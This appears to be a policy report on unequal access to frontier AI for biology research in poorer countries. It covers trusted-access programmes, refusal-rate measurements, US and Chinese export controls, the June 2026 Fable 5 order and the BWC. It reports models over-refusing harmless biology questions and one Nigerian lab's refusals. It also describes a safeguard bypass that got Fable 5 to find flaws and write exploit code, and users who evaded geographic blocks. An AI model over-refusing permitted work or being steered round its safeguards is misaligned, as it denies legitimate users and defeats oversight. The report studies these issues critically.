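Rosalind Biodefense looks like the best route for a laboratory in a lower-income country because it is free and OpenAI invites qualified applicants from anywhere. *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists disease surveillance, epidemiological modelling and the development of medical countermeasures among the eligible subjects, so work on a Lassa vaccine ought to qualify. Applicants must write a proposal with a budget, explain how they will share their results and describe their security controls. OpenAI does not give detailed feedback to those it turns down.

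When OpenAI launched the programme, it named partners including two large American laboratories and the vaccine coalition CEPI, whose work includes the current Ebola outbreak. People in countries with Ebola could therefore benefit from GPT-Rosalind even if no laboratory there has an account, though CEPI would choose the projects.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table gives the price per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. A laboratory would pay $320 a month to send the model 20 million tokens and get back 4 million, which is trivial for a drug company but could be a serious expense for a department in Malawi.

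Free credits can cover such bills, but they don't remove the blocks. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, and any researcher may apply, according to *Expanding support for scientists*. In October the company extended the programme through 20 foundations, institutions and research groups around the world, according to *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). But Anthropic tells applicants that the programme cannot give them access to nonpublic models, so a virologist who won credits could still be unable to use Mythos.

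OpenAI also separates financial support from permission to use its restricted models. Its *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives approved faculty and postdoctoral researchers three free Plus seats for up to 12 months, but anyone who wants to use GPT-Rosalind must apply separately.

Google tightened the restrictions on its general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in mid-2026. Marshall and colleagues gave it 398 risky biology questions, and it refused 45.5 percent of them in May and 73.5 percent in July. Nearly all the July refusals came from an API filter that had produced none in May. Google DeepMind also chooses who may use AlphaProteo and the AlphaFold 3 weights.

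### Limits by country and limits by contract

The Academic Plan is the only programme in the table limited to a single country. The others exclude people mainly by requiring a certain kind of contract or institution, although some countries are outside the companies' service areas altogether. OpenAI offers its free academic seats only in supported countries, and Anthropic limits where Claude is available. Governments can also add limits. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes a United States order that briefly blocked foreign users from Fable 5.

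Contract limits also exclude people in rich countries. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan complains of paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus multiplies. An American doctoral student in immunology could not apply as an individual, even though the student had already given OpenAI an identity document and was willing to undergo a background check.

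The thread shows that the contract requirement can shut out working scientists even where access isn't restricted by country. It can't be used to estimate how common these problems are, because people rarely post on a forum to report that a product worked. Another user in the thread worried about scientists in Brazil and other countries where access to computers, reagents and institutional support is already unequal. They thought AI models could reduce those barriers, but that limiting access to selected institutions would add another.

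A public university in a poorer country can't use the free Academic Plan because of its location, and it may not be able to afford an Enterprise or Business agreement. Opening the Academic Plan to universities abroad would solve the first problem and much of the second, because the seats are free. But a researcher whose university won't sign would still need a way to apply alone. Anthropic already lets independent researchers apply as individuals for cybersecurity access, though only at the "Defense" level, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Biology may deserve more caution, but the company evidently thinks it can verify some people without an employer's signature.

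Soon after GPT-Rosalind's launch, the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani advocacy group, asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who defines a "legitimate" user and what will ensure fairness for researchers outside Western institutions. At present, American companies define the term, sometimes with their government's help. Anthropic developed its access programme for life scientists in partnership with the US government, and OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to "select U.S. government and allied partners". A public health institute in Pakistan has no equivalent government support for its application.

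The foundation's note is short, attributes its concerns to unnamed experts and gives no example of a company refusing a Pakistani scientist. It also calls for stronger government oversight, which might not help Pakistani researchers if that oversight came from the US government.

### A Lassa vaccine project in Nigeria

One Nigerian researcher has described such a refusal. After Lassa fever surged again, Nigeria's government asked scientists to develop vaccines. The researcher's laboratory, which works with bacteriophages, planned to use reverse vaccinology. In this method, scientists start from a pathogen's genome and use software to find epitopes, the small pieces that the immune system might recognise. They can then make and test these pieces without growing the virus.

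The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek how the genetic diversity of Nigerian Lassa strains should guide the choice of sequences for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek answered more fully and then helped design the epitopes. The laboratory is now ready to display them on the surface of phages and test them as a vaccine.

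This is one person's account, and it omits the wording of the requests and the versions of the models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. No experiment has yet shown that DeepSeek's help was useful. The account is still plausible, because Lassa is a dangerous virus and Anthropic says that Fable 5 reroutes virology requests. The researcher supports biosecurity safeguards, but wants developers to test them outside Western countries and doubts that they reduce risk if a blocked user can open another chatbot.

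### How often models refuse harmless questions

Marshall and colleagues provide the most systematic measurements. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions, which the team put to 52 models ten times each. Models should refuse to answer 249 of the questions for almost everyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and should be answered only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are safe for anyone, although many are close to restricted topics because they deal with virology, biosafety or the history of bioweapons.

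Most models answered more than 98 percent of the safe questions, and the exceptions were mainly Anthropic's most heavily protected models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7 percent of the safe questions, or about 34 of the 144, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21.3 percent. The refusals clustered near the boundary between safe and unsafe questions, so virologists would probably encounter them most often. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as requests for practical instructions.

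Strictness did provide some protection. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 percent of the 398 questions in the two risky groups, more than any other model. But greater strictness need not make a model much less useful to honest users. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter between May and July, its answers to the safe questions barely changed.

These figures probably understate what a researcher like the one in Nigeria loses. The study counts a refusal of a dual-use question as correct, because an unverified member of the public should not get an answer. A scientist who studies Lassa virus may need answers to many of those 149 questions. If no programme will verify the scientist, a model can refuse every one of those questions and still get a perfect score for avoiding excessive refusals.

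The test also cannot show inequality between countries, because a question typed in Lagos presumably triggers the same classifier as one typed in Boston. The inequality arises afterwards, when the Boston researcher's university can apply for free access to GPT-Rosalind. Refusal rates among real users in each country would be more informative, but the companies do not appear to publish those either.

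### Do blocked users just switch models?

The Nigerian researcher's doubt has become a common argument against safeguards. The argument is that a blocked attacker can and will get the same help from a more permissive model, so the block does little except inconvenience honest people. The refusal tests support the claim that blocked users can get help elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive of the 52 models, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions. Asking five more models raised the total only to 388.

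Switching between the large American companies works less well. Four of their leading models together answered about 60 percent of the risky questions in July, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered none that the others had not.

The graders recorded only whether a model gave the substance of what the user had asked for, not whether the answer was accurate or complete enough to act on. Marshall and colleagues also note that open-weight models, which make up much of the permissive group, are still less capable than the best closed ones.

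The behaviour of suspicious users suggests that this gap matters. In 2026 Anthropic cut off several researchers whose activity looked like possible bioweapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They had reportedly got round geographic restrictions to reach Claude and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they meant harm. Permissive models were freely available, so they probably went to this trouble because they thought Claude was better for the job. An honest scientist in a country without access to Claude might get round the restrictions for the same reason, and would look suspicious too.

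How much a block hinders honest users and attackers depends on how far the next available model lags behind the blocked one. Choosing representative virus sequences for a vaccine is fairly standard computational work. If DeepSeek does it as well as Claude, the refusal may have delayed the Nigerian researcher by an afternoon, and it would have delayed an attacker by about as long. If only the strongest model can work out why a difficult experiment keeps failing, a block might completely stop both an attacker and a vaccine project.

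The argument about switching is therefore a strong objection to blocking help that weaker models already give reliably, since such blocks waste many honest people's time and protect almost nobody. The argument is weak when only the best models can give the help, and honest researchers without trusted access lose the most in those cases.

Defenders of the blocks can reply that if open-weight models take a year to match today's best, governments have a year to improve DNA screening and stockpile vaccines. This is a good reason to restrict a new model temporarily, provided that somebody uses the time. But companies release new models every few months, and each can start a new period of restriction, so a laboratory that waits for each restriction to end would stay about a year behind.

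Companies have widened access after a cautious start, so it would be unfair to treat the first terms of a pilot as permanent. Within seven months of launching GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI had extended it from American enterprises to American university laboratories and to biodefence projects worldwide. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 in June, but had enrolled the first life scientists in its Mythos programme by late August and expanded that programme by November.

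The order in which the companies widen access still matters. OpenAI gave free academic seats first to laboratories at American universities, which are among the most likely in the world to be able to afford them. A public university in Nigeria must still buy an agreement or win a place in the biodefence programme, neither of which DeepSeek requires.

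## How do export controls reach AI models, and on which countries would they fall?

OpenAI could open its free academic seats to Nigerian universities, but export controls leave a company much less choice because they are laws with civil and criminal penalties. Governments also use them to decide which countries may have a technology, so they are closer than any company's terms to what critics mean by technology denial. The US control list does not appear to have an entry for biological AI models, but existing rules apply to some of them indirectly. In June 2026, the US government also used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two frontier language models.

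### From control list to licence

American export controls matter most here because American companies and institutes build many of the leading models. The main ones are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

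An exporter first checks whether the regulations apply. They exclude published information and fundamental research, which is roughly research that scientists are free to publish. If the regulations apply, the exporter looks for the item on a control list. Each entry gives the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. An exception may let the exporter ship to some of those destinations without applying for one. If no exception fits, officials review an application under a stated policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't mention can go to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed ones such as Iran.

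Many of the biological entries come from the Australia Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), for example, revised its controls on genetic elements and genetically modified organisms to match decisions the Group made in 2021 and 2022.

The bureau can also act without the list, by sending a single company a confidential letter saying that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter.

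### Why open models escape and closed ones may not

Export controls largely exclude models whose weights are published. A scientist in Dhaka can download and run AlphaFold 2 or RFdiffusion3 without anyone's permission. Most of the tools in the Global Risk Index's top band are also open source, so export law probably does little to restrict them. A developer who withholds a model out of caution loses this exclusion, so the controls apply mainly to developers who were already being careful.

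Even a closed model doesn't automatically need a licence, since no list entry covers model weights. Export law is more likely to apply to the model's answers. As Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, the regulations control proprietary information about how to produce dangerous pathogens, such as Nipah virus, and toxins, such as ricin. A model trained only on public papers might combine them to produce information that no paper contains, and that information might count as controlled technology. If the model gave it to a foreign national, the developer might have exported it.

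Nobody has settled how broadly this theory applies, but it gives companies a legal reason, besides the fear of misuse, to block detailed virology questions from abroad.

The rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Suppose a company in San Francisco wants two visiting virologists, one Belgian and one Ghanaian, to check confidential notes on how well its model explains the production of Nipah virus. Certain biological technologies can go to Australia Group members without a licence, so the Belgian can probably start at once. Ghana isn't a member, so the company may have to apply for a licence for the Ghanaian and wait a month or more. A university team that intends to publish its work can often rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, but a company's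 confidential test results don't qualify.

A second set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers biological agents designed or modified for military use. Under these rules, even the Belgian would need government authorisation.

AI companies usually want to finish safety tests within weeks. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel warn that some may therefore admit only US citizens as testers, or test less. OpenAI complained to the White House about the same problem in October 2025 and asked for a general authorisation. The Nigerian Lassa researcher wanted safeguards to be tested with scientists from outside Western countries, and the deemed export rule makes that harder too.

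The bureau can already grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel also propose an exception for approved testing organisations, possibly limited to foreigners from low-risk countries. With that limit, the exception would help the Ghanaian only if officials counted Ghana as low-risk. The Belgian often needs no licence under the ordinary regulations.

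### The instruments that produce the data

In January 2025 the bureau restricted two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because of biological AI tools. The first is high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells at once. The rule covers those with at least 26 detectors or channels and those that analyse a full spectrum of light. The second is certain mass spectrometers for "top-down" proteomics, in which scientists study proteins without first cutting them into pieces. The bureau left out many instruments that US regulators have cleared as medical devices.

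The bureau argues in *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) that these instruments produce large, high-quality biological datasets, which "countries of concern" could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its examples include human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials "and possibly biological weapons". Biological weapons come last and are qualified by "possibly", so military competition seems to have motivated the rule at least as much as pandemic prevention did. The rule's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), said the bureau had aimed the controls at countries of concern while preserving responsible use elsewhere.

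Exporters need no licence to ship the instruments to a group of mainly wealthy partner countries. Most other countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Bangladesh, are in Country Group B, and an exception lets exporters ship there without applying for a licence. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the exception leaves out Iraq and Pakistan. Officials refuse applications by default for China, Russia, Iran and several other states, which in January 2025 included Myanmar and Cambodia. They decide the remaining applications case by case, including those for Laos and Tajikistan.

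The bureau expected about 1,170 more licence applications a year and estimated the burden at 580 hours of work, or half an hour per application. That estimate covers only the exporter's time on the form, not the weeks a buyer may wait for a decision.

This rule will affect few laboratories in the poorest countries. The instruments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most of these laboratories probably couldn't afford them even with a licence. The rule is more likely to affect a well-funded immunology group in Lahore. Pakistan complained of technology denial under the BWC for years, and this American rule about biological data treats it less favourably than India or Bangladesh.

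### A map of the world that lasted four months

The AI diffusion rule, also of January 2025, was a much broader attempt to sort countries. The outgoing Biden administration wanted the most advanced AI chips and models to go mainly to places it trusted. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule let 18 allies and partners import advanced chips freely. Applications to export chips to countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Other countries could import chips up to a national quota, after which officials would refuse further applications. An exception allowed small amounts outside the quota.

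The rule also created the first list entry for model weights. It applied to closed models that had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations to train, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Officials would presume approval only for the favoured countries, which *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* lists:

- Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- Canada
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom

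All 18 countries on the list are rich. India was left off despite its Australia Group membership, but so were Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, so poverty was not the criterion for exclusion. Universities in Malawi and Poland would have faced the same presumption of denial for closed weights.

The rule would have had almost no direct effect on specialised biological tools. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The tools were also too small to reach the rule's computation threshold. Engineers often estimate training computation as six operations per parameter for each unit of data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2 percent of the threshold.

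The rule covered the weights of frontier language models, but their developers rarely give those weights to anyone. Researchers in Nairobi could have continued to use hosted models, and a further exception would have let American companies store weights on secure servers in most countries. The rule would have affected a national computing centre that wanted thousands of chips more than a biologist who used a chatbot. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also directed cloud companies to ask customers who trained a large model whether they meant to export it.

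The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The country groups therefore show what the administration that wrote the rule thought reasonable, but not how much the policy would have hindered researchers.

### Designed DNA as a controlled export

H.R. 6624, a bill in the US House of Representatives, concerns the output of biodesign tools. According to the bill-tracking site Congress.wiki, it would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require licences for sending foreign "entities of concern" digital files that encode synthetic DNA or RNA designed by a person or an AI system. The bill keeps the existing exclusion for published information, so sending a sequence from an open database would not need a licence, but emailing an unpublished design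 might.

The bill ties its entities of concern to an existing legal list of countries of concern, so a university in Ghana would not normally need to worry. It might need to if it shared a project with a Chinese institute, because the bill also covers re-exports. An American partner might then want to know who else would see each file. Congress.wiki warns that vague terms such as "digital sequence" could discourage ordinary collaboration.

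Representative Warren Davidson introduced the bill on 11 December 2025, and Congress.wiki listed no further action as of May 2026. Unless Congress acts within weeks, the bill will lapse in January 2027 with the other unpassed bills. The controls closest to biological AI models have therefore targeted the instruments that supply their data or the sequences they generate, and only the instrument rule became law.

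### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

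A cybersecurity concern, not a biological one, prompted the order. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

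Anthropic shut off every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's internet address gives a rough location but doesn't distinguish a Kenyan student in Boston from an American one. Many requests also come from company software that serves hundreds of employees, so the person behind a request may not have an account. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that the government's real goal was to stop everyone from using the models (*The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*).

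The Commerce Department began restoring access on 26 June, when it dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

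### Was it an export at all?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was doubtful. The deemed export rule requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is hard to describe as one, because users never receive the weights or the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

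The government's best answer concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Enough of these replies might amount to a partial copy of the original model. The Harvard essay counters that ordinary software already raises a similar problem. Experts can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet under the regulations, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export.

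The order also cited a provision on military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreigners. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the controls. Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties had already written to Lutnick. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether other public models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

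Kessler told Congress in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need the formal agreement of other departments. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". By then the government had restricted access to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A court might rule that hosted access is not an export, but companies will probably obey without waiting for a ruling.

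### Reactions, and what biologists lost

Dozens of cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, because it also stopped people from finding and fixing flaws in their own software. Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, called it a "very blunt instrument" that would put people off American suppliers and help Chinese ones. The order also applied to close allies. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, noted that it could stop Anthropic's own employees in Canada and Britain from using the models.

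AI came up repeatedly at that month's meeting of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports calls there for international cooperation and a trusted access scheme. If only G7 governments negotiated the scheme, it might protect users in France and Japan from the next order without helping those in Malawi.

Biologists lost little help with biology during the 18 days, because Fable 5 had blocked almost all biology requests since its release and Anthropic's older models stayed available. After Fable 5 returned, the biodefence writer mattsbiodefense (2026) reported in *Five Things* that they could not get it to do anything remotely biological, including interpreting laboratory data on a molecule's structure. Researchers who had begun using the model for writing or ordinary coding lost more.

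Under the order, foreigners from poor and rich countries, such as Malawi and Norway, lost access at the same moment. The partial reopening treated foreigners unequally, because access then depended more on employment than on citizenship, the order's original basis. For those few days, a Nigerian employee of an approved American organisation could use Mythos 5, while a Nigerian at home could not.

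A longer order of the same kind would push companies to collect passports. In the earlier example, an automated check rejected the Lassa virologist before anyone looked at her identity document. Under such an order she could show her passport, but it would prove that she was foreign.

### Limits from the Chinese side

Woodward fears that users will switch to Chinese models, and the researcher in the Nigerian Lassa project did switch to DeepSeek. But users can switch only if those models remain available, and on 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not the use of a model through a website, an app or a programming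 interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

The Nigerian researcher could therefore have used DeepSeek in the same way under the draft. A hospital group in Nairobi that wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model on local servers might have to wait for a licence from Beijing. The draft is almost the reverse of the American order of June, which cut off people who only used a model over the internet.

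China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. American officials have said much the same about their own controls. Exporters must now register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Published models would remain the safest choice for a researcher who doesn't want to depend on either government. Future releases would still be subject to licensing, even if it is simpler, and China could tighten it.

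American chip controls also affect countries that are not their real target. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials fear someone there might divert them. Data centres with an American parent company are exempt, so a Brazilian university that wants its own advanced chips may have to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same chips nearby and rent them out.

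### Where the burden falls

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | China and Russia | Poorer countries under US arms embargoes | Other lower-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on unpublished pathogen technology | In force | Licence | Licence | Licence, except for Australia Group members |
| Cytometers and mass spectrometers | Took effect January 2025 | Presumed refusal | Licence, with some presumed refusals | Mostly exempt, but not Pakistan |
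| AI diffusion rule | Withdrawn May 2025 | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal | Chips up to a quota; presumed refusal for the largest closed models' weights |
| H.R. 6624 | Bill, no recorded progress | Licence for entities of concern | Licence only for entities of concern | Licence only for entities of concern |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Lifted June 2026 | All foreigners barred | All foreigners barred | All foreigners barred |
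| Chip rule of November 2026 | In force | Licence, including for remote use | Licence, including for remote use | Licence for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and some others |

The heaviest restrictions fall on rivals of the United States, and American officials are fairly open about intending this. The charge of technology denial accurately describes the instrument rule's treatment of China, whatever one thinks of the reasons for it. China also has more ways around the restrictions than any other country, because it builds its own models and can afford to develop its own instruments.

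Poor countries under arms embargoes get less attention. The US list has long included the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic, Somalia, South Sudan and Haiti. These embargoes respond mainly to civil wars and armed groups, not to competition in AI. But officials who write a rule for China often reuse the whole embargo group, because it already exists in the regulations. The Democratic Republic of Congo has had more Ebola outbreaks than any other country, and a laboratory in Kinshasa needs a licence for a flow cytometer that one in Nairobi can import without applying. The United States would lose little by exempting such countries from rules about AI and biological data, provided that officials still checked for buyers acting on behalf of someone else.

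The formal restrictions are light for Malawi, Ghana and Bangladesh, which are neither rivals nor under embargo. Sending them unpublished pathogen technology requires a licence, as it does for most countries outside the Australia Group, and an order against all foreigners also covers them. Neither restriction applies only to poor countries, although rich countries are much more likely to belong to the Group.

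Sellers' caution could matter more than the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier must pay a lawyer $500 to confirm that an order needs no licence, and sees a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would cost $1 million. The expected cost of the order is then $1,500. The supplier would accept an order from a large institute that brings in $10,000 in profit before these costs, but not one from a small laboratory that brings in $1,200, although both sales are legal. The supplier can also spread the lawyer's fee over a regular customer's many orders, which again favours large institutions.

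After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their users were foreign nationals, and to review their controls for any frontier model in case the government restricted another one. The easiest way for a cautious company to follow that advice is to give foreign partners an older model. Such over-compliance is a plausible harm, but its size is unknown, because there is no count of the companies that have done this and the bureau's estimate of 1,170 extra applications for instruments isn't broken down by country.

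An order against hosted access would probably hurt poorer laboratories more than richer ones, even if it applied to both equally. A German institute that lost a hosted model could run a large open-weight one on its own processors by the following week. Many laboratories in Ghana would have to find another host, and another government could order that host to stop too.

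## Could perceived denial weaken support for AI biosecurity rules?

Export controls on AI are light for most poor countries, but resentment over even a small loss of access can affect policy. Rules on biological AI tools and DNA orders work best if many governments adopt them, because a supplier or laboratory can operate anywhere. Some of those governments have complained for decades under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) that they are denied technology. If they come to see AI controls as another such denial, they may be less willing to cooperate.

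### Does Article X cover AI models?

The BWC dates from 1972 and doesn't mention software. Article X protects the exchange of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins. Model weights could count as technological information, since they store what a computer learned from biological data. Hosted access is a less clear case because the user never receives the model, but the answers are also information. The required link to biological agents or toxins probably limits the article more. A model trained on Lassa genomes to help design a vaccine clearly has that link, while a chatbot that edits a grant application doesn't.

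Parties to the BWC meet about every five years for a review conference, where they can agree on how to understand the treaty. Lawyers can use these understandings as evidence of the treaty's meaning, though the understandings don't amend it. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes several that are relevant to AI. Six conferences between 1986 and 2016 noted that states should not use Article III to restrict transfers of knowledge, technology, equipment or materials for permitted purposes. The conferences of 2006, 2011 and 2016 also urged countries with advanced biotechnology to promote its transfer "on an equal and non-discriminatory basis".

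A Pakistani diplomat could build a reasonable case from these statements. "Technology" easily includes a protein design model, and an access rule that sorts applicants by country is hard to call non-discriminatory. The same three conferences also asked for "positive measures", which suggests that suppliers should do more than refrain from blocking sales.

But those three conferences also called for "effective national export controls", so that governments authorise transfers only for purposes the treaty allows. All the parties at those conferences, including the critics, therefore accepted licensing in principle. The diplomat can object to a particular refusal, or to a rule that singles out Pakistan, but not to having a licence requirement.

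The supplier can rely on Article III, as it would when refusing to sell a fermenter. AI arguably strengthens this defence, because a government can at least ask where a fermenter is, but nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. The supplier therefore has to decide before releasing them.

However, a supplier that relies on Article III is treating the model as a means of making biological weapons, which makes it harder to argue that the same model has too little to do with biology for Article X to apply. The treaty's ban on weapons covers new technologies because it depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden techniques. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of Richard Guthrie's reports on BWC meetings, explains that the ban extends even to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. If the ban covers new technologies, it would be odd for the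 treaty's promise of exchange to cover only those that existed in 1972.

Article X is probably best read as covering many biological AI tools without entitling anyone to a particular one. It promises the "fullest possible" exchange, and a government can say that sharing a model trained on dangerous viruses isn't possible without breaking Article III. The BWC has no court to decide whether that is right. Governments can consult one another under Article V, but a supplier that disagrees can keep refusing.

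### When the refusal comes from a company

Most refusals to provide AI tools come from companies, and the Biological Weapons Convention binds only states. International law treats a company's conduct as a state's only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directs or controls that conduct. A government that complained about a refusal would therefore have to show that another government was responsible. It would also have to show that the refusal concerned biological technology.

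| Refusal | Did a government decide? | Did it concern biological technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind turns down a request for the AlphaFold 3 weights | No | Yes |
| Anthropic rejects an applicant to its life-science programme | Not directly, though the US government helped develop the programme | Yes |
| The US government bars foreigners from Fable 5 in June 2026 | Yes | Barely, since the concern was cybersecurity and the model already blocked most biology |
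| US officials refuse a licence for a flow cytometer | Yes | Yes |

Only the cytometer clearly meets both conditions, and it is a laboratory instrument, not an AI tool. If American officials helped choose the criteria for the Anthropic programme, a rejected institute in Karachi could argue that the company was applying government policy. The argument would be stronger if the officials also chose which applicants to accept.

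Critics can argue instead that a government is at fault for failing to act. Under Article X, parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange, so perhaps the United States should press its companies to admit foreign scientists. The comparison with Article IV weakens this argument. In Article IV, each party promises to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory, which plainly includes controlling private laboratories. Article X contains no similar promise to make private owners share, and few governments have shown any wish to order their own drug companies to give away patents on that basis.

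Since the 1970s, the Non-Aligned Movement has nonetheless pushed for the article to be read as a duty to support development, rather than only a promise not to hamper it. Under that broader reading, offering free academic seats only to American universities looks like a failure to facilitate, even if no American official took part in the decision. Most Western governments have never accepted this reading.

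### What governments have said about AI

The main forum for these arguments is a Working Group that the BWC's parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It covers seven subjects, including cooperation under Article X, new science, and ways of checking compliance. It also has to design two permanent bodies, one to organise cooperation and assistance and one to give governments scientific advice.

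Governments discussed scientific developments at the sixth session of the BWC Working Group in August 2025. South Africa spoke for the African Group, Uganda for the Non-Aligned Movement, and China for itself, Brazil and Pakistan, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Some countries focused on new threats and others on the benefits of cooperation, but neither side criticised the other's priorities. In several statements, delegations linked the two by saying that responsible innovation supports the right to peaceful uses. In the same week's debate on cooperation, delegations repeated their old positions on sanctions and export controls and made no progress.

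Some delegates wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic" so that it would not go out of date. The October 2025 draft therefore refers to "emerging and converging technologies". It encourages governments to watch for risks and opportunities, and says they should consider national circumstances when developing measures against misuse. This wording can cover AI without settling who should have access to it.

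AI was more prominent a year later. The Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August 2026 session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. Meyer warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse, and spoke of opportunities for medicine.

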